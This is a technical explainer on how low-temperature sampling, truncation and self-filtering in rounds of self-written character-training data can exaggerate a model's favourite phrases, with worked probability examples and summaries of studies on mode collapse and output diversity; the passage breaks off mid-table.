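# How low-temperature sampling and self-filtering can exaggerate traits in a model's self-written persona data

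## What is self-written persona data, and what counts as exaggeration?

Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text is likely to continue. After this first stage of training, called pretraining, a model can continue a legal brief as readily as a forum argument, and it has no consistent manner of its own. Developers give it one in later stages of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the part that shapes personality, values and manner *character training*, and says that its core trade-offs were still unknown in 2026.

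Models write much of the text used for character training. The developer describes a character, the model writes answers in that character, and the answers become training examples. *Persona data* is training text in which a model speaks or describes itself in an intended character. This report covers persona data that a model wrote for the assistant's own character. It does not cover simulated survey respondents or customers, which are also often called personas.

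The method needs few human writers, but it risks exaggerating the habits of phrasing that every model has. If something in the process favours those habits over everything else the model might have written, each round of training on its own writing can strengthen them until a light trait becomes a tic.

### A model as a probability distribution over texts

A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

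P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A computer generates text by drawing one token according to the model's probabilities, appending it, and repeating. Two runs on the same message can therefore produce different answers, and the model is in effect a distribution over all the answers it might give.

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to be curious, and the assistant sometimes opens an answer with "What a fascinating question". When a user asks why cats purr, the model might give "What" a probability of 0.25 as the first word. Given the words before it, "a" might then have a probability of 0.8, "fascinating" 0.5, and "question" close to 1. The product is 0.1, so about 10% of answers open with the phrase. This is the phrase's *trait rate*, the proportion of outputs that show a given trait or expression. The rate results from four token probabilities rather than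 an explicit setting, so changing any of them changes the rate. If the probability of "What" rose from 0.25 to 0.5, the rate would double.

### One round of self-written training

A *round* is one pass of generating text, selecting from it and training on the remainder. It has four steps.

1. The developer prompts the model with a description of the character and with user messages to answer.
2. The model generates drafts, one or several per message. Low-temperature sampling enters here. *Temperature* is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before each draw: below 1 it raises the share of the likely tokens, and at exactly 1 it leaves the model's distribution alone.
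3. A person or a program selects which drafts to keep. *Best-of-n* enters here: the model writes n drafts per message, and only the one that a scorer ranks highest survives. *Self-filtering* enters here as well. In that case the scorer is the model that wrote the drafts, or a close relative of it, and it may favour its own turns of phrase.
4. The developer trains the model on the kept drafts. The resulting model can write the drafts for the next round.

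Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes a loop like this for Claude 3, the company's first model to go through character training. Claude wrote user messages relevant to a trait, such as questions about values or about Claude itself. Anthropic then showed it the list of traits, and it wrote several responses to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted the character. Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model, which learns to predict which response would rank higher and supplies the signal for training the assistant. In an interview quoted by Lambert, Amanda Askell, who worked on the character at Anthropic, said the process uses no human data. Researchers still played a large part, because they wrote the traits and closely checked how each one changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's account shows that the loop is used in industry, but it gives neither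 a temperature nor a number of drafts, and it does not show how strongly any of the three mechanisms acted.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long description of the values and conduct it wants from the model. Anthropic wrote that Claude uses this document to produce many kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses and responses in line with the document's values. The company can use all of these to train future versions, so one round of generating data and training on it may stretch from one generation of the model to the next.

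### Two ways to train on the kept drafts

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate example texts. It makes each token in the kept answers more probable given the tokens before it, by minimising the sum of −log P(token | preceding tokens) over the data. The model therefore learns to match the frequencies in the data. If 30 of 100 kept answers open with "What a fascinating question", a model that fits them well will open about 30 in 100 answers that way, and a higher rate would fit the data worse.

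*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) works on pairs: for one message, a chosen response and a rejected one. It compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before this training, and minimises

−log σ( β × [ log(P_new(chosen) / P_ref(chosen)) − log(P_new(rejected) / P_ref(rejected)) ] )

Here σ is the function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference copy. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. As Lambert points out, both probabilities often fall during training, the rejected one by more. Suppose each response starts with a log-probability of −50, and training lowers the chosen one to −52 and the rejected one to −60. The gap has grown from 0 to 8 and the loss has fallen, although the chosen response is now less likely than it was. The lost probability has moved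 to texts outside the pair, and it is hard to predict what those texts look like.

If a catchphrase tends to appear in the chosen responses but not in the rejected ones, DPO pushes the model towards using it, and the pairs contain no target for how often it should appear. The setting of β and the amount of training limit this push. Developers can combine DPO with SFT, as *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) did, using DPO first and then SFT.

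### Three changes that can come apart

*Exaggeration* means that a trait's rate or intensity is higher than in the preceding model, or higher than the intended character calls for. In everyday speech the word also covers a loss of variety, which is distinct from a rise in rate or intensity.

Suppose the curious assistant has four ways of showing curiosity and uses at most one per answer. The figures below are invented.

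| Out of 100 answers | Starting model | The phrase spreads | Other expressions vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "What a fascinating question" | 10 | 30 | 24 |
| Asks the user a follow-up question | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Brings in an unexpected connection | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Admits to being puzzled | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| None of these | 76 | 56 | 76 |

When the phrase spreads, its use triples, and the number of curious answers rises from 24 to 44. When the other expressions of curiosity vanish, the number of curious answers stays at 24. A count of curious answers would show no change in this second case, but a regular user would notice that the assistant now has only one way of being curious and uses it more than twice as often as before.

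The table would not show a rise in intensity, because there would still be ten answers even if they all began "What an absolutely fascinating, wonderful question!"

So whether a trait is reported to have grown depends on how growth is measured. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own outputs for many rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score each response for the strength of a trait from 1 to 100. They call a rise in the score amplification, a fall decay and a roughly steady score maintenance. A run counts as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, its average score is at least 15 points higher than that of the seed model, which is the model they first trained to have the trait. The threshold is meant to keep ordinary scoring noise from being counted as growth.

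An average of this kind combines how often a trait appears with how strongly it appears. If half of a model's answers score 40 and the other half score 10, the average is 25. That average rises to 40 if the trait spreads until every answer scores 40, or if the higher-scoring half climbs to 70 and the rest stay at 10. Both cases just meet the threshold, but they would feel quite different to a user. The score also doesn't measure whether the follow-up questions have disappeared.

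Roe and colleagues measured variety separately, using the branching factor, which gauges how widely a model spreads its probability over possible continuations. In DPO runs on a trait of superstitious optimism, the branching factor at first rose with the trait, so the answers became both more superstitious and less predictable. It dropped in the runs where the text became incoherent. A trait and variety can thus increase together for a time, and anyone who judges exaggeration by a narrow range of phrasing would miss this growth in the trait.

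Whether a trait counts as exaggerated also depends on whether it is compared with the preceding model or with the character the developers intended. The preceding model gives a definite baseline, but some increase over it may be the purpose of the training, since Anthropic wanted Claude 3 to show more curiosity than an untrained assistant would. The intended character is a fairer standard but a vaguer one, because developers describe traits in words without specifying how often they should appear. Anthropic wrote that it did not want Claude to treat its traits as rules without exceptions, and that it meant only to "nudge" the model's general behaviour.

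The definition of a persona in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) helps a little in identifying exaggeration. The paper defines a persona as the traits, values and stylistic habits that persist across everything one speaker writes. Behaviour can still vary by situation, as when a person writes formally at work and casually to friends. On this view, how a character responds to circumstances is part of the character. An assistant that finds every question fascinating, including a request to convert inches to centimetres, is therefore exaggerating a trait, even if nobody specified how often it should show it.

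### Why copying alone does not exaggerate

A model that learns from its own output does not necessarily become an exaggerated version of itself. Suppose it samples at temperature 1, keeps every draft, and refits perfectly by SFT on an unlimited number of them, with the same prompts in training as in generation. The refitted model is then the same as the original, because among all distributions, the one that gives samples from the model's output distribution q the highest average log-probability is q itself. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) relies on this standard fact.

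The phrase appears in 10 per cent of the drafts, so refitting sets its new rate, r, to the value that maximises 0.1 × log r + 0.9 × log(1 − r). With natural logarithms, this expression equals −0.346 at a rate of 5 per cent and −0.362 at 20 per cent. Its maximum, −0.325, is at exactly 10 per cent, so refitting leaves the rate unchanged. The same is true of every other expression, including the rare ones, and in the next round.

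Mixing in other data need not change this result. Ferbach and colleagues show that training on a fixed blend of all earlier models' outputs also keeps the distribution constant once the blend is established. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) shows that when each round adds real data to the generated data and samples are unlimited, retraining the model that best fits the real data produces the same model, even if it is too limited to match that data exactly.

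This baseline is neutral, not stable. In a loop that uses only its own output, nothing pulls a rate back once it has moved. A model that uses a phrase 12 per cent of the time copies that rate as faithfully as it would have copied 10 per cent, so small pushes in the same direction add up. If some step multiplied the odds of the phrase by 1.2 in every round, a rate of 10 per cent would reach about 41 per cent after ten rounds. Selection works this way. In the equations of Ferbach and colleagues, each round multiplies a text's probability by a factor that increases with its score. Without selection, the factor is 1 for every text.

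Character training often breaks the condition about prompts on purpose. Suppose a description of the curious character raises the phrase from 10 to 40 per cent while the description is in the prompt. If the developer then trains on those drafts with the description removed, a model that fits them perfectly will use the phrase 40 per cent of the time without the description. This first increase is how the method instils a trait. But if the developer adds the description again in the next round, when the model has already absorbed it, the rate may rise further even without any effect from temperature or selection. Researchers therefore have to hold the prompt fixed to attribute an increase to either of those mechanisms.

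Real rounds also use a limited number of drafts, so a rare expression can drop out of the data by chance even when no step selects against it.

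## Why does a model have favourite expressions before it trains on itself?

A loop that copies a model's output faithfully keeps each expression at its starting rate, and in chat assistants those rates are already very uneven. A character in a story could have any of thousands of names, yet a model may put much of its probability on a handful. Researchers call this concentration *mode collapse*, after the mode of a distribution, its most probable value. It is different from model collapse, the damage that builds up when models train repeatedly on generated data.

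### The lighthouse stories

Mode collapse is easy to see in short stories because a bare request for a story leaves almost everything open. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five such requests, including "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model. Each model answered each request 1,000 times, which gave 20,000 stories. Hamilton and Mimno then extracted character names, places and professions, and used a statistical cut-off to find a core of 11 especially common words.

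At least one of the 11 core words appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of them, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. The other eight are Mara, Elara, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno tested the simplest explanation, that the models had read many stories about lighthouses, by checking 2,700 contemporary novels and the training data of OLMo 3. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo 3, publishes that data. The figures below are occurrences per million words. *Post-training* means all training after pretraining.

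| Word | Generated stories | Novels, 2007–2021 | Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | Fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

Frequency in the data doesn't explain the model's preference for the 11 words. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in the novels, and 46 times as frequent as in the post-training stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, just under 4%, contain any of the 11 words. The share is 3.0% in the data for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% in the data for DPO and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. A model that matched these frequencies would use one of the words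 in perhaps one story in ten.

One weakness of the comparison is that many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, which leaves little room for a lighthouse keeper. The words may appear in more than 4% of answers to bare requests, and a model could have learned that higher rate. But the concentration also appears when the request is more specific. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) covers 44,782 stories written by 20 models in four languages, nearly all of which had to include five given things. With no instruction about names, a model still gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters on average. In French, Leo is the most common name in both the models' stories and the birth register, but it accounts for 16.6% of the generated characters and 0.7% of births.

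The rise from 3.0% to 10.9% is only weak evidence that the later stages of training are responsible. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen response in each DPO pair. If lighthouses were equally common in the rejected stories, the pairs would not train the model to write more of them. Hamilton and Mimno also did not retrain OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories to see whether the habit disappeared. They speculate that training against copyrighted characters and adult content leaves the blandest stories as the safest choice, and they leave testing this to future work.

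A model may also pick up some favourites from older models, by training on their writing before it ever trains on its own. The row for Elara shows that the name is practically absent from the novels but fairly common in the post-training stories, which suggests that people did not write all of those stories. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and several GPT models among the sources of OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples.

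### Raters who prefer familiar text

A more general explanation, from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), is that the people who judge responses have a *typicality bias*: they tend to pick the more conventional of two equally good responses. The idea comes from psychology, where experiments have found that people prefer familiar things and more readily believe text that is easy to process.

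Zhang and colleagues write the score that a rater gives to a response y as

score(y) = usefulness(y) + α × log P_base(y) + noise

P_base(y) is the probability of the response y under a base model, which has only been pretrained. It serves as a measure of how typical the text is. If α is above zero, raters reward text for being typical.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and each standard deviation of extra typicality raised a response's odds of being rated more helpful by 42 to 47%. In four more preference datasets, the preferred response was also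 the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of these, so the bias may not be confined to people.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clear, fluent writing is more probable and more helpful, so part of the measured α may reflect a reasonable preference for good prose.

The bias matters because training can amplify it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the model with the highest average score, minus a penalty of β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. With the score above, the best solution is

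P_new(y) ∝ P_base(y)^γ × exp(usefulness(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several responses are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. An exponent above 1 widens the gaps between likely and unlikely responses. Low-temperature sampling has a similar effect during generation, but the exponent reflects a change in the model itself.

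The curious assistant's four expressions appeared in 10, 8, 4 and 2 of every 100 answers, so their shares of the curious answers are 42%, 33%, 17% and 8%. For simplicity, this example treats each expression as a complete response and all four as equally useful. If γ is 2, training squares the rates, and the shares become 54%, 35%, 9% and 2%. "What a fascinating question" now has a larger share, although no rater thought it more useful than the alternatives. Much of an assistant's personality consists of choices like this, where correctness doesn't determine which phrase to use.

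The strength of the effect in practice is much less certain. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for responses of n tokens is 1 + α/(nβ). With α at 0.57, β at 0.1 and 100 tokens, the exponent is about 1.06, and the leading phrase's share would stay close to 42%. Putting 0.57 into the original formula instead gives an exponent of 6.7 and a share of 82%. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that the bias exists, but it does not show that it is large enough to produce the lighthouse stories.

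Training can also concentrate a distribution without any such bias. Reinforcement learning usually maximises *expected return*, the average reward, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to this objective. A model gets the highest average by always giving the best-scoring answer, even if the runner-up scores almost as well. The KL penalty counters this pressure but doesn't remove it, and developers have to tune it carefully. In the formula above, even with α set to zero, an advantage of 0.2 in usefulness multiplies a response's relative probability by about 7 if β is 0.1.

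### How supervised fine-tuning narrows a model

Both explanations concern scores and preferences, but much of the narrowing happens earlier in training. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems by Tulu 3, another open model family, differed in meaning. The figure was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore happened before any training on preference pairs.

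The choice of fine-tuning data seems to matter a great deal. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of OLMo 3 trained through the same sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. The Think version learned from reasoning texts written by just two models. It lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning during SFT and only another 4% during DPO. The Instruct version, which learned from a broader mix of sources, lost 38% during SFT and another 23% during DPO. Both ended with a little over a third of the original variety, whereas models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

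This experiment is confounded because the Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT model and recovered some of what that model had lost. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so their figures mix the effects of training and sampling. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from SFT. A student trained only on examples written by two models learns the range of those two, and self-written persona data comes from just one model.

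Ordinary checks of quality and vocabulary can miss this kind of narrowing. On creative-writing prompts, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model also preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### Why sampling at temperature 1 does not guarantee variety

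Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so an option with nearly all the probability is chosen nearly every time.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to pick an option according to stated probabilities, and repeated each request 200 times at temperature 1. For all six distributions they tested, the model gave one option in over 94% of calls. When told to give A 70% of the time and B 30%, it gave A all 200 times. When they swapped the two figures, it gave B all 200 times. The model evidently used the stated probabilities only to identify the likelier option.

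Free choices were less extreme but still far from random. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of calls when the range was 1 to 10. It called heads on 85% of coin flips.

Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between the top two options in *logits*, the raw scores a model turns into probabilities. For the 70/30 choice, the gap was 14.75, which makes the first option about 2.5 million times as likely as the second. Temperature divides the gap, so at 2, the highest setting OpenAI's interface allows, the first option is still about 1,600 times as likely. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of around 17. Across the stated distributions, the gaps ranged from 3.75 to more than 16, and no permitted temperature could correct even the smallest.

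Training seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues measured the distance between a model's choices and the stated probabilities, with 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. For OLMo-2, an earlier model in the OLMo series, the distance was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Base models were imperfect too, but in each of three other model families, the instruction-tuned version (trained to follow requests) was further off than its base.

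Picking a number is a much simpler task than writing an answer in character, and longer text has more points where random sampling can change the result. Even in the lighthouse study, no single name or place came near 94%. Still, the number-picking experiment shows that a developer cannot assume a temperature of 1 will produce varied drafts.

### Prompts that bring back some variety

Asking for many answers at once can recover some of the missing variety. GPT-4o could not pick at random when it gave one answer at a time, but when Jang and colleagues asked it for a list of 20 picks in a single call, the lists came within 0.05 of the stated probabilities on every task.

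Verbalized Sampling, the method Zhang and colleagues' paper is named after, uses this. The prompt asks for, say, five responses with their probabilities instead of a single response. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the measured variety of ordinary prompting. With the Tulu model after DPO, it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

The probabilities stated in Verbalized Sampling may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a plain request for many answers at once did about as well or better. Across 100 answers to simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% with Verbalized Sampling. Llama 8B, a smaller model, did slightly better with Verbalized Sampling, covering 93.8% compared with 92.4% for the plain request.

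Telling a model what to avoid works less well, because the model tends to settle on a new favourite. When Jang and colleagues ruled out 42, GPT-4o answered 37 in 52% of calls. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 most common names, the leading name's share of characters fell to 8%, but new favourites appeared, such as Hemlock in one Gemma model. In English stories, the share of characters with names found in US records also fell, from 52% to 20%, because the models turned to invented names. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names had no reliable effect. By analogy, if a developer bans "What a fascinating question" from persona data, another stock opening may take its place.

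Mozo Quesada and colleagues had more success by keeping a running count of names. The model first writes the story with blanks for the names and then proposes several sets of names, and a program rejects names that have already become too common. The chance that two randomly picked characters share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation, and it controlled only names.

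### When fine-tuning restores diversity

Fine-tuning can also widen a distribution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measured variety by the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. If an assistant used four openings equally often, the collision probability would be 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If it used one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each, the probability would be 0.52. Dividing the model's collision probability by that of the people it should imitate gives a ratio. The ideal ratio is 1, and a higher ratio means the model's answers vary too little.

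Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models, of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the ideal on every survey. In a second experiment, the models learned from people's solutions to programming problems. Two started with too much variety and two with too little, and all four moved closer to the human level.

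A model that fits its target distribution closely enough must have about as much variety as the target. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of the two differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. SFT works to reduce that divergence, and if it drops to 0.01, the collision probabilities can differ by no more than 0.1.

The guarantee depends on a close fit, and small datasets can do harm. Qwen3.5-2B, which began nearest to the human level, at first got worse on all three surveys, with a ratio of 2.22 on one, then recovered with more data. The experiments did not test preference training, and choosing from a list of survey options is far simpler than writing in character.

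Reinforcement learning can do something similar if the reward depends on how often each answer appears. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, rewarded a small model for outcomes it produced too rarely and penalised it for those it produced too often. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, training reduced the model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, which was still too high. The best method without training removed only 19% of the error across their tests. Supervised training on the target probabilities can also correct the mismatch, but in their experiments it damaged the model's general abilities.

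All these training remedies depend on a target from outside the model, such as people's answers or stated probabilities. Self-written persona data has no such target unless the developer adds one, so fitting the data more closely only reproduces the old model's favourite expressions more exactly.

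## What does low-temperature sampling do to those favourites?

Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes a model's favourite expressions appear in its drafts more often than its own probabilities imply. A model that imitates those drafts learns the higher rate, whereas faithfully copying a sample taken at temperature 1 would leave the rate unchanged.

The sampler divides every logit by the temperature T before turning the logits into probabilities. This is the same as raising each probability p to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

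qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The denominator is the same for every option, so it cancels when one option is compared with another:

q_a / q_b = (p_a / p_b)^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. If one phrase is five times as likely as another, a temperature of 0.5 makes it 25 times as likely, and 0.7 makes it about ten times as likely. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely option.

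### How the effect compounds

Suppose a developer samples drafts at temperature T, trains the model on them, and repeats. Let p be the original model's probability of producing a given draft. If each training run fits the drafts perfectly, the model's probabilities are proportional to p^(1/T) after the first round and p^(1/T²) after the second. After n rounds they are proportional to p^(1/Tⁿ), which is equivalent to sampling the original model once at temperature Tⁿ.

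Take a phrase with a 5% share of an assistant's openings, and 95 alternatives with 1% each. At T = 0.7 the formula gives:

| Round | Effective temperature | Odds of the phrase against one alternative | Share of the phrase | Share of each alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 to 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 10 to 1 | 9.5% | 0.95% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 27 to 1 | 22% | 0.82% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 109 to 1 | 53% | 0.49% |
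| 4 | 0.24 | 815 to 1 | 90% | 0.11% |

The first round looks harmless because the phrase, though nearly twice as common, still opens fewer than one answer in ten, and each alternative is about as common as before. Most of the damage comes in rounds three and four. A milder temperature only delays it. At 0.9, the phrase opens 11% of answers after four rounds and 40% after nine.

These are the shares when people sample the finished model at temperature 1. If the developer also serves the model at 0.7, users get the shares one row further down the table. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* that the temperatures used to sample the training drafts and the finished model multiply in this way, provided that training fits the drafts exactly.

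They also tested how well the rule holds for a real model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on its own solutions to programming problems, sampled at temperatures from 0.5 to 2, and then ran each resulting model at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. A curve based only on the product of the two temperatures explained 75% of the variation in how many test problems the models solved. This is reasonable but indirect support for the rule, because a benchmark score doesn't measure how often any phrase occurs. The experiment also covered only one round of training.

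### Why only the front-runner keeps growing

The phrase in the table comes to dominate because no other opening is nearly as likely. Suppose instead that the phrase starts at 5%, one rival opening at 10%, and 85 others at 1% each. Over four rounds at T = 0.7, the phrase goes to 8%, 12%, 11% and then 5%, while the rival rises to 22%, 50%, 81% and 94%. After a fifth round, the phrase is below 2%.

A formula from Zhang, Bai and colleagues explains why a phrase can gain share and then lose it. As the exponent increases, an option's share grows as long as its log-probability is above the average for all options, weighted by their current shares. At first the 1% alternatives hold most of the weight, so a 5% phrase is well above average. As the rival gains share, the average rises towards the rival's log-probability and passes the phrase's, so the phrase starts to lose share. The most probable option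 is the only one that never falls below the average, so it never loses share.

Low temperature therefore exaggerates a model's defaults, so a character trait grows only if it is already the default. An assistant that ends 5% of its answers with a pun and 10% with "I hope this helps!" will in time lose the puns. Many quirks that make a character distinctive will fade in the same way, because a plainer phrasing is more likely.

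Describing the character in the prompt can change which expression is most likely. In the earlier example, a description raised "What a fascinating question" to 40%. If six other openings have 10% each, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises that further, to 55% of the drafts. The same temperature could thus strengthen the traits that the description makes dominant and weaken the ones it only hints at.

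### Why sharpening tokens differs from sharpening whole texts

Temperature acts on each token separately, although so far each opening has counted as a single choice. In the earlier example about purring cats, "What" had a probability of 0.25 as the first word, followed by "a" at 0.8, "fascinating" at 0.5 and "question" at nearly 1. Suppose "What" competes with "Cats" at 0.5 and "Purring" at 0.25, "a" has one competitor, and "fascinating" competes with five adjectives at 0.1 each.

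With perfect refitting at T = 0.7, the rate of the full phrase starts at 10%, then moves to 12.5%, 13%, 10% and 5% over four rounds. "Fascinating" is the most likely adjective, so the share of answers beginning with "What" that continue with the whole phrase rises from 40% to 99%. But "Cats" is the most likely first word, so the share of all answers that begin with "What" falls from 25% to 5%.

Sharpening whole texts can give the opposite result from low-temperature sampling, which sharpens each token choice in turn. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls it a common misconception that low-temperature sampling amounts to raising the probability of each complete text to a power. Suppose a model has four possible answers. One opens with "What a fascinating question" and has a probability of 0.4, and the other three begin with "That" and have a probability of 0.2 each. At T = 0.5,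 probabilities are squared and then rescaled to sum to 1. Low-temperature sampling applies this to the first word, where "What" has 0.4 and "That" has 0.6, so the "fascinating question" answer falls to about 31%. Squaring the probabilities of the four complete answers instead raises it to about 57%.

- If the sampler squares whole texts, the fixed phrase has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, and the three others together have 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. The phrase rises from 40% to 57%.
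- If the sampler squares first words, "What" has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and "That" has 0.6² = 0.36. The phrase falls to 31%.

*Power-SMC* (2026) explains that temperature sampling rescales the probabilities at every token, while sharpening whole texts rescales them once, over all complete texts. Token-level sampling therefore adds up the probabilities of all the continuations of "That" before squaring, so their combined probability counts when the model chooses between "That" and other tokens. Sharpening whole texts squares each continuation's probability before adding them up, which lowers the share of an idea that the model can express in many ways and raises the share of one that always takes the same form.

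This difference limits where the compounding formula applies. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) derives the formula for a model's entire output distribution and presents it as exact. For text of more than one token, it holds exactly for each choice of next token, but generally not for whole answers. The preference training described earlier, in which raters reward typical responses, does act on whole responses, as would choosing finished drafts by their likelihood. Those steps could therefore make a catchphrase with fixed wording more common while low temperature makes it less common, even in the same model.

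### What top-k and top-p do instead

Developers often combine temperature with *truncation*, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw. *Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens. *Top-p*, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps more tokens when the probability is spread more evenly. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. With this order, a low temperature also makes top-p stricter, because fewer tokens are needed to reach p.

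Truncation doesn't change the relative odds of the options it keeps. In the example with 95 alternatives, top-k with k = 50 keeps the phrase and 49 alternatives, which raises the phrase from 5% to 9.3%. With perfect refitting, later rounds change nothing, because only 50 options remain. Top-p at 0.95 removes five alternatives in the first round, which raises the phrase to only 5.3%, but it keeps removing alternatives in later rounds until each remaining option has a share above 5%. The phrase reaches 6% after four rounds and stops at 26% after about 40. Both effects are much weaker than that of a temperature of 0.7. However, truncation removes rare expressions, and their disappearance is an early sign of model collapse.

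In practice top-p can act faster, because it removes more alternatives as the model becomes more confident. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.95, trained it on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. This top-p setting leaves only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.95. This was true of 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds.

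The *entropy* of the model's answers, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over the next token, fell by 60% over four rounds, even though the temperature was never below 1. Top-p explained only part of this. Sumit and colleagues had also trained on every answer twice per round, which pulls the model towards the one answer it happened to draw. Training once instead of twice raised the share of entropy kept each round from 80% to 94%, while switching off top-p alone raised it to 86%. With both changes, entropy barely changed, going from 0.292 to 0.296 over four rounds, as the theory of neutral copying predicts, though this result comes from a single run. The questions also had short factual answers, which leave much less room for style than a conversation.

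### An experiment with six sampling rules

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared sampling rules over many rounds of training. They used two small models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million), and split Wikipedia articles into 512-token pieces. They first fine-tuned each model on the human-written pieces to make generation 0, then prompted it with the first half of each piece to generate a new second half. For each later generation, up to generation 9, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the second halves generated by the previous generation.

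The table gives scores for generation 0 and generation 9. *Diversity* is low when a text repeats its own word sequences. *MAUVE*, which has a maximum of 100, measures how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing. The human texts score 88.8 for diversity.

| Sampling rule | GPT-2 diversity | GPT-2 MAUVE | SmolLM2 diversity | SmolLM2 MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.0 → 0.7 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 7.0 → 3.0 | 4.3 → 1.1 |
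| Beam search | 16.8 → 10.9 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 6.8 → 2.9 | 3.9 → 1.1 |
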